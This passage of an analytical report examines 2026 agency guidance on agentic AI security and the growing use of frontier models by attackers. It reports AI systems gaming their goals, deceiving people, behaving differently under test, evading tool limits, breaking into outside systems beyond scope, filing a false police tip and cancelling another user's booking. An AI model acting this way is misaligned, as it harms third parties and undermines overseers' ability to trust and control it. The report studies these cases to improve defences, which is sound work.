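Some of the recommended controls would not help here. The agencies want agents to prove their identity cryptographically before every privileged action, and to prove that they are running unmodified code. The procurement agent would pass both checks. The checks are useful against an impostor who has stolen an agent's key, which the agencies describe as a separate danger.

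Some controls would help by reducing the agent's authority or tying it to one task. The company could remove the agent's right to change bank details. It could issue a credential that expires after one invoice, so that an attacker's invoice would need a new one. It could also require an employee to approve large payments. The agencies recommend all three kinds of control, and none of them requires the agent to recognise the trick.

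### Gaming, deception and behaviour under test

The agencies give better examples of behaviour risk in the text that follows the scenario. In *specification gaming*, an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In their example, an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. This improves uptime but leaves known weaknesses open.

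The shop's chatbot took a similar shortcut with its false refund message, which earned it a good score. The uptime example is easier for a security agency to adopt because its shortcut creates a vulnerability for attackers to exploit. But the agencies' definition also covers shortcuts that only violate the intent of a goal, so it includes the refund message.

The agencies first write that agents can do things that "humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive", which leaves open whether an agent intends anything. They then make the stronger claim that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", such as misreporting their actions to avoid a shutdown or concealing vulnerabilities they have found.

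The agencies cite no studies for this, although evidence exists. Alignment researchers at Anthropic have published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. In the company's earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. This research shows that models can deceive people, but it does not measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

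The claim that agents may act differently under evaluation has the largest consequences for security work. A firewall responds to testers and attackers in the same way, so a test shows how it will handle an attack. If an agent behaves better when the situation looks like a test, a good result may be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment. The agencies attribute this difference in behaviour to designers optimising agents to do well on key tests.

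An agent can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The misconfiguration doesn't fully excuse the model's behaviour, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real.

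The behaviour category also includes prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning, because the agencies define it to cover the ways agents "become exploitable". A company that files an incident under "behaviour" therefore doesn't know whether to look for an attacker. The American guide of October 2026 is clearer on this point because it includes the question of whether anyone directed the agent's action.

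### Remedies from security and from AI safety research

Most of the recommended practices would be familiar to a security team, but a few come from AI safety research. The example of the agent that disables updates illustrates the difference.

| Measure | Origin | Effect on the agent that disables updates |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access control | Stops it, unless managing updates is part of its job |
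| Short-lived credentials | Access control | Little effect while the agent works on its assigned task |
| Isolation | Network security | Limits the damage if an attacker uses the open weakness |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Both fields | Stops it if somebody has classed disabling updates as high-impact |
| Reward modelling | AI safety research | Can make the shortcut unattractive during training |
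| Capability elicitation | AI safety research | Can reveal before deployment what the agent is able to do |
| Interpretability | AI safety research | May help to explain why the agent did it |

In *reward modelling*, a developer trains a second model to score an agent's actions roughly as people would, then uses the scores to train the agent. Suppose the agent earns one point for every hour of uptime, and a weekly update causes half an hour of downtime. Disabling updates gains the agent half a point a week. If the reward model deducts five points for each week without an update, disabling updates instead loses the agent four and a half points a week. The agencies recommend the technique for detecting specification gaming, which is probably optimistic, because somebody has to foresee the shortcut or teach the reward model to recognise it, and an agent can learn to game the reward model too.

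*Capability elicitation* means trying hard to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it many attempts. If an agent finds a way around a restriction in 2 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of seeing the agent succeed at least once is about 87 per cent. Extra attempts help much less if the agent holds back whenever it detects a test, because the attempts are then no longer independent. This supports the agencies' advice to vary the conditions and timing of evaluations.

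*Interpretability* research examines what happens inside a model, not only its outputs. The agencies recommend using its tools to "ensure observability" of an agent's decisions, but "ensure" is too strong. BSI had already questioned the use of explanation methods in audits, and CISA and its partners had called it an open question whether such tools were adequate for industrial plants.

Only someone who can train the model can use reward modelling. The agencies address their advice on training and evaluation mainly to developers and vendors, and suggest that operators consult it when choosing a product. A shop that has already bought its agent has to rely mostly on limited access, human approval and monitoring. It can also follow the agencies' advice to check important statements against another source, which would probably have caught the refund message.

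### Whether existing security frameworks are enough

The agencies want organisations to deal with agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". They run on ordinary hardware and software and share networks with other systems.

The practical case for this is strong. A company's security team already has logs, an incident plan and the authority to disconnect a server at any hour. A new team for AI behaviour would need all of these, and the two teams would have to agree on which was responsible for an incident before either could act. In the example of the warehouse cameras that ignore people in green jackets, nobody knows at first whether the cause is an attack or bad training data.

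Security teams also have experience with insider threats. An employee who commits fraud has a valid password, so companies divide sensitive tasks between people, limit how much one person can pay out, and protect logs from the people whose actions they record. The same approach can work for a model. A zero trust design that limits the damage when an attacker controls the model should also limit the damage when the model goes wrong by itself.

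The objection is that access control only determines what an agent is allowed to do. The uptime agent's job may be to manage updates. In that case, its identity is genuine, its permissions are correct, no intruder has compromised it, and its code is unmodified. Removing its control over updates would make it useless.

Better isolation would have prevented the four break-ins involving Claude, since the internet connection was a mistake. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, however, the evaluators had deliberately given Claude internet access, so a check on whether the model was allowed online would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

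The comparison with employees also has limits. Unlike agents, employees can lose their jobs or go to prison, and two employees rarely have exactly the same weakness. The agencies recommend having several agents approve actions of moderate importance. If two agents each wrongly approve 5 per cent of bad requests, and their errors are independent, both will approve only one bad request in 400. But two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure could be close to one in 20.

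AI developers have drawn the opposite boundary. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic covered harm that comes largely from a model's actions and left out threats in which people's harmful intentions are central. Both kinds of analysis could miss an attacker who exploits a model's habit of gaming its goals.

Safety engineers have a method that covers both. The guidance recommends *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) and its security version, and refers readers to *Systems thinking for safety and security*, a paper by William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT. Young and Leveson argue that security analysis should begin with the losses an organisation wants to prevent, instead of with the attackers it expects. For the uptime agent, the analysis might go like this:

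1. Name the loss: somebody steals customer data from a server.
2. Name the dangerous condition that leads to it: the server runs for weeks with a known weakness.
3. Map who controls what. The agent controls the updates, and its managers see only the uptime figure.
4. List the commands that could create the dangerous condition, such as disabling an update or postponing it for too long.
5. Look for everything that could lead to those commands, including an intruder, a badly chosen goal, an ambiguous request or a software bug.

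The remedy might be a rule that no server goes more than 14 days without its security updates. Software outside the agent's control would enforce the rule, and managers would see the age of the last update beside the uptime figure. The rule would protect the server whether the agent had gamed its goal or obeyed an attacker. But this method requires people to anticipate the dangerous commands, and a general-purpose agent can do many things that nobody has listed.

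The agencies are therefore right about who should be in charge, but adding a chapter on AI to existing frameworks will not be enough. A framework that starts from attackers will tend to miss an authorised agent with a badly chosen goal. STPA would fill some of that gap, yet the agencies place it near the end of the guidance, among measures against future risks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has since broadened its position. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and accessed the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, it asked organisations for "strong model alignment, safety testing and cyber security controls". This use of "alignment" is much closer to the researchers' meaning than the one in the 2023 guidelines.

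### The gym booking

On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to a case from the news. According to Information Age, an Australian named Andrew had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular assistant program, to book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book classes months ahead, beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the first person's place as a test, which moved him to third, and then could not restore the place.

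The story comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and some readers doubted it. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top companies will usually refuse to do such things. The booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a place was the one who held it, which is a common type of flaw.

ASD classed the incident as specification gaming. That label fits the early bookings better than the waiting list, because Andrew had asked to move up the list, which required somebody ahead of him to leave. A considerate person would have understood that he wasn't asking for anyone to be removed.

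Two measures could have protected the other customer. The booking system could have checked who owned the place, which works equally well against an agent, a malicious customer or a bug. Or the agent could have needed Andrew's approval before cancelling, as ASD advises where other users may be affected. Approval is less dependable because it relies on the agent to describe its plan clearly. If the agent had asked only for permission to "test the waiting list", Andrew might well have agreed.

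Least privilege on Andrew's side would have helped only if he had blocked the agent from cancelling anything, because the agent needed his gym account and the flaw apparently let one customer cancel another's place. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would not have helped, because booking a gym class sounds low-risk and Andrew had no way to know about the risk, which came from what the agent could reach.

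Commentators disagreed about what kind of problem this was. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, took it as a warning that AI will find and exploit any vulnerability. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) treated it as an alignment problem, in which agents improvise ways to reach the goals people set. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that it was a "textbook alignment failure" but that fragile infrastructure was the real risk. These views are compatible, because either a sound booking system or a more restrained agent would have prevented the incident. Only the agent's restraint or a limit on its actions can stop it from exploiting a vulnerability that nobody has found yet.

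### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

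On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a tip form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was working on a task to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about the murder. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. The police treated the tip as spam, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

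Anthropic had already taken one of the precautions in the guidance by giving its agent explicit rules about what it must not do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because a list of prohibitions covers only what its author thought of. However, an agent that could only read pages could not have performed many of the example tasks.

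Isolation would have worked better, because the tip would not have reached anyone if the evaluation had used copies of web pages. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Agents in everyday use are harder to isolate because they often need the live web.

Faster monitoring would have shortened the delay but not stopped the tip, which took only a moment to send. The volume of activity also makes human review difficult. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken one person more than 380 working years, so the company used Claude to review them. The agencies also warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, but a model that reviews another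 model's work may have the same weaknesses.

The gym's supplier had a flaw to repair, but the police form worked as intended, since a tip line has to accept messages from strangers. The false tip might not count as a control incident under the American definition of October 2026, which requires an agent to compromise limits set by its operator, because Anthropic had set no limit on using forms. Security controls could have kept Claude away from the page, but once it was there, only better judgement by the model would have prevented the false tip.

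### Advice for low-risk tasks and agents in critical ones

The agencies' plainest advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet the same introduction says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". When it announced the guidance, CISA (2026) also described agents as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments. The agencies give no figures, but by their own account many organisations had already gone beyond this advice when the guidance came out.

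Private users have also given agents access to sensitive data. According to Information Age, OpenClaw became popular with people who wanted to hand over personal chores and parts of their work, and it connects to email, calendars and payment services.

The guidance also covers more than low-risk tasks. It recommends that both agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, and that high-risk agents be placed in separate domains. An organisation that followed the main advice and used agents only for low-risk tasks would need neither measure. The agencies probably wanted a cautious default for newcomers and some protection for everyone else. They also advise starting small, expanding an agent's autonomy gradually and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature. But they don't define "low-risk" or name a test that an agent should pass before it takes on more important work.

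The advice also leaves few uses for agents. The agencies suggest that organisations consider eliminating some low-value repetitive tasks, which may be less risky than automating them. A company that followed the advice strictly would use agents only for tasks that are worth doing but would cause little harm if they went wrong. Most companies that pay for agents want more than that, so the low-risk rule is the part of the guidance they are most likely to ignore.

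Neither BSI nor ANSSI co-authored the guidance, probably more because it was a Five Eyes publication than because they disagreed with it. BSI had joined the operational technology principles five months earlier, and the two agencies' own zero trust principles give similar advice.

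## Frontier models as a tool for attackers in the 2026 warnings

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the six Five Eyes cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page statement warning executives that a company can be attacked with AI even if it uses none itself. The statement presents AI mainly as a tool for attackers, who may use it against any computer system they can reach. A company's own AI agents would give attackers one more way in.

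### The warning and earlier forecasts

The agency heads write that AI makes attacks faster, larger in scale and more sophisticated, and that they expect frontier models to surpass what the industry anticipates. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they add. This prediction is hard to check because they don't say what will happen within those months and cite no tests or incidents, though such omissions are normal in a short message to executives.

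Britain's NCSC had already published forecasts that are easier to check. Its assessments use terms with fixed probability ranges, so "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent and "almost certain" means about 95 per cent or more.

In January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a two-year forecast. The agency expected AI to help attackers most with *social engineering*, or manipulating people, because language models can write phishing emails without the usual spelling mistakes. Novice criminals would gain a lot from this, but nothing in *lateral movement*, where an intruder goes from one computer to others on the same network. More sophisticated uses of AI would need good training data, expertise and money, which would give states an advantage. The agency assumed there would be no major AI breakthrough in the period, but warned that one could change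 the outlook for finding and exploiting software flaws.

By May 2025, the emphasis had moved from emails to security flaws. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC considered it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and write *exploits*, the code that takes advantage of them. It thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still be needed. It also saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by then, so it expected a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace and a large number that didn't.

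### How AI shortens the time before an attack

When a software maker fixes a flaw, it also helps attackers to find it. A typical attack on a newly fixed flaw goes like this:

1. The maker releases an update, usually with a short description of the problem.
2. An attacker compares the updated program with the old one. The changes show where the flaw was.
3. The attacker writes an exploit and tests it on an old copy of the program.
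4. The attacker scans the internet for computers that still run the old version, and attacks them.

A capable model can speed up every step after the first. It probably helps most with the middle two, which used to need scarce specialists. In 2025 the NCSC reported that the time between disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation had already shrunk to days.

Suppose attackers need ten days after an update is released to produce a working exploit. A company that installs the update after 30 days is exposed for 20 days, while one that installs it after seven days isn't exposed at all. If AI cuts the ten days to one, the slower company's exposure rises by 45%, to 29 days, and the faster company's rises from zero to six days. Faster exploits therefore make the most difference to companies that used to install updates soon enough to avoid exposure.

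Installing updates quickly does not protect against a *zero-day*, a flaw that attackers know about before any fix exists. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns that frontier models find new flaws efficiently, which helps both software makers and attackers.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

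The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at this level before April 2025.

A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed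 a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

A success rate of three in ten can still be useful to an attacker, who can choose among many victims. At that rate, attacks on 100 equally weak networks would lead to about 30 takeovers.

Real networks are usually harder to attack, however. AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

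The institute has since tested models on Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. Two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results show what someone with unrestricted access could do, such as a thief who had stolen the weights, rather than what an ordinary customer could do.

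In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but by February it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Capabilities would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

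Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence in June, describes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but it is weaker evidence that such models are harmless, because attackers may need months to put a new tool to use.

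### The attacks since September

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks" had hit organisations in several sectors. These programs let a model plan an attack and run hacking tools. Developers made them for security testers, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers.

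Artex attracted the most attention of any framework. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The NCSC found that these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. They can find a forgotten access key in minutes when it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. But the frameworks gave attackers no ability they could not already get elsewhere, and exploited no new weaknesses. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though stealthier versions could change that.

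The agency's technical staff are in a good position to judge, but Martin gives no count of incidents for the "marked rise", so outsiders cannot tell whether attacks rose by a fifth or tripled. Part of the increase may reflect how easy these frameworks are to notice.

Only three weeks earlier, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Yet Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Both accounts can be true, because software makers were using AI to find unknown flaws, while attackers were using it to look for old mistakes, which take less effort to exploit.

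Restricting the best models delays their spread but doesn't prevent it. AISI found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On the more recent estimate, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. That period includes the start of the attack wave, but the timing may be a coincidence, because attacks on old weaknesses don't require such a strong model.

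### How the forecasts held up

| NCSC forecast | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2024: novices gain nothing in lateral movement over the next two years | Less than three months after that period, a model took over a whole test network by itself |
| May 2025: the main development is finding and exploiting flaws | Mythos Preview and later models did both in tests |
| May 2025: AI improves existing techniques and does not create new kinds of attack | The attacks since September used no new weaknesses |
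| May 2025: criminals get around safeguards and misuse AI tools made for security testing | Attackers use testers' frameworks with open models or resold access |
| May 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely before 2027 | Models managed them in tests; the real attacks that the NCSC described were noisy and used known weaknesses |

The NCSC was mostly right about what attackers would do with AI, but seems to have underestimated how soon the models would be able to work alone. Its forecast on automated attacks has not clearly failed, because the evidence against it comes from a test network rather than a real victim, and "unlikely" meant a chance of up to about one in three.

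NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends the agency's forecasts to 2028. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Horne now expects AI-powered attacks to probably reach Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The most likely targets include legacy technology with known vulnerabilities, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

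### The five actions

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies list five practical actions in their June statement and acknowledge that "these actions are not new". The shop from the earlier examples could take all five even if it had never bought a chatbot.

To reduce its attack surface, the shop would disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online. Its stock system, for example, may be reachable from the internet only because an engineer once had to repair it from home. Once that connection is removed, an automated search can't find it, whatever flaws the system has. The shop's website has to stay online, so some risk remains.

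Patching faster shortens the exposure in the calculation above, but an untested update may break something. A shop loses money, for example, if an update stops its tills working on a Saturday. The agency heads single out operational systems, which often have long update cycles, as a particular risk.

The agency heads call legacy systems "strategic liabilities". If the maker of the shop's old accounting software has stopped issuing fixes, the software will stay exposed for as long as the shop uses it. Replacing such systems can be expensive, and a shop that can't afford it could at least isolate them from the rest of its network.

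*Strengthen identity and access controls.* The shop would limit who can reach its important systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly. This blocks an attacker who has found a forgotten password or key. It helps less against an exploit that bypasses the login page, though tight permissions would still limit how far the intruder could go.

The agency heads want organisations to assume that breaches will occur, rehearse their incident response plans and focus on containing damage quickly. AI makes quick containment more important because it speeds up attacks. For example, if only a manager is allowed to disconnect a server and that manager is asleep, an automated attacker may control the network by morning.

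The agency heads also urge organisations to use AI for defence, for example to find flaws earlier and notice unusual behaviour. This advice is sensible, but David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on, according to Martin. Defenders need more reliable tools than attackers do, because a defensive tool that wrongly disconnects a shop's tills once a week is not useful, even though an attacker can benefit from a tool that fails nine times out of ten.

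### Whether the basics are enough

The list's generic advice, which a security agency might have given ten years ago, still seems to be what most organisations need. In the NCSC's experience, established good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks since September, which suggests that attackers mostly come in through old weaknesses. Many organisations have never followed the advice. In June, Horne said that too many significant incidents were still possible because "the fundamentals are not in place".

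But this evidence comes from attacks that the NCSC saw, and noisy attacks are the easiest to see. It also covers only the tools of autumn 2026. The two OpenAI models took over the Zero Energy network every time, even though it had stronger security controls than the earlier test network. A company that has done the basics well is safer than one that hasn't, but it can't assume that the basics will stop the next generation of models.

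A related objection is that people cannot install updates as fast as AI can produce exploits. Time is a bigger problem than the number of flaws, because one update may fix hundreds of them. On 1 December, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC also warned that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

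Patching within hours is realistic for a bank with a security team on duty all night. A shop with one part-time technician could do it only by letting software update itself and accepting that an update will sometimes break something. A hospital or power plant may not be able to take that risk. For such organisations, isolating systems and rehearsing recovery will probably help more than trying again to patch faster. Both also help against zero-days.

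These measures cost money. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. A statement addressed to boards makes sense here, because technicians already know they should replace old systems and it is usually executives who refuse to pay.

### Who has to act

All five actions are for organisations that might be attacked. The agency heads also want secure-by-design to become standard practice, and they end by calling on "leaders across industry – including vendors" to act. They don't ask the companies that build frontier models for anything specific, such as testing models for hacking ability before release, giving defenders access to new models first, or detecting customers who use them for attacks.

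Developers were already doing some of this voluntarily, and the six agencies had no obvious way to compel them. But the omission is hard to square with the agencies' own reasoning. Their 2023 guidelines made the provider responsible because customers lack the expertise to judge the risks, and a shop has even less influence over a model it doesn't use. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, had already urged policymakers to treat these capabilities as a national security risk requiring urgent action. In October, BSI's president criticised the AI providers, as described earlier.

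American officials have made demands of developers, mostly in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The article does not name the models or give the officials' reasons, so readers cannot judge whether the interventions were justified or consistent, and a company that wanted to comply in advance could not find out what standard to meet.

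### The NSA and cryptography research

The best-documented case concerns mathematics. Much of the cryptography on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. If somebody found a much better way to reverse one of these calculations, every product that relies on it would become weaker at once. Everyone would have to switch to a different kind of cryptography, and attackers could still decrypt any old messages they had recorded before the switch.

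From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government that their models were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

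It is less certain whether all three companies paused. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that this was unclear. Reuters reported the same day that all three had paused, with Anthropic holding back since October and Google since November, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026).

The government went public on 2 December with two notices that were hard to reconcile. The NSA alone described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both can be right if the danger is serious but some way off, though a manager who read only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

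Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. The companies do not name the affected algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

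The companies did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also argued that cryptography becomes trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break it, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

The case for a pause is that organisations need years to change their cryptography, compared with hours to install a software update, and a leaked method could do enormous damage in the meantime. But if a rival laboratory would make the same discovery within a few months, a pause protects very little and delays the warning that would persuade organisations to change. A compromise is to continue the research, keep the methods secret and announce only that a weakness exists. That is close to what the two companies describe, although rivals would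 learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

The companies' deadlines suggest that they take the danger seriously. They had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. In the 4 December assessment described earlier, France's ANSSI set the end of 2030 as the target for sensitive systems. But ANSSI based its reassurance on an attack that Anthropic had published, so the reassurance does not cover weaknesses the companies have kept secret.

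The NSA is considering going further. According to Faisal, Reuters reported proposals to require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms, and to give the NSA a first look at significant findings. The limit on commercial users could also hinder researchers who test cryptography to strengthen it. The first look is more of a problem because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, so it would have a reason to keep some findings secret. Organisations elsewhere that still used the weak algorithms would then not know to replace them.
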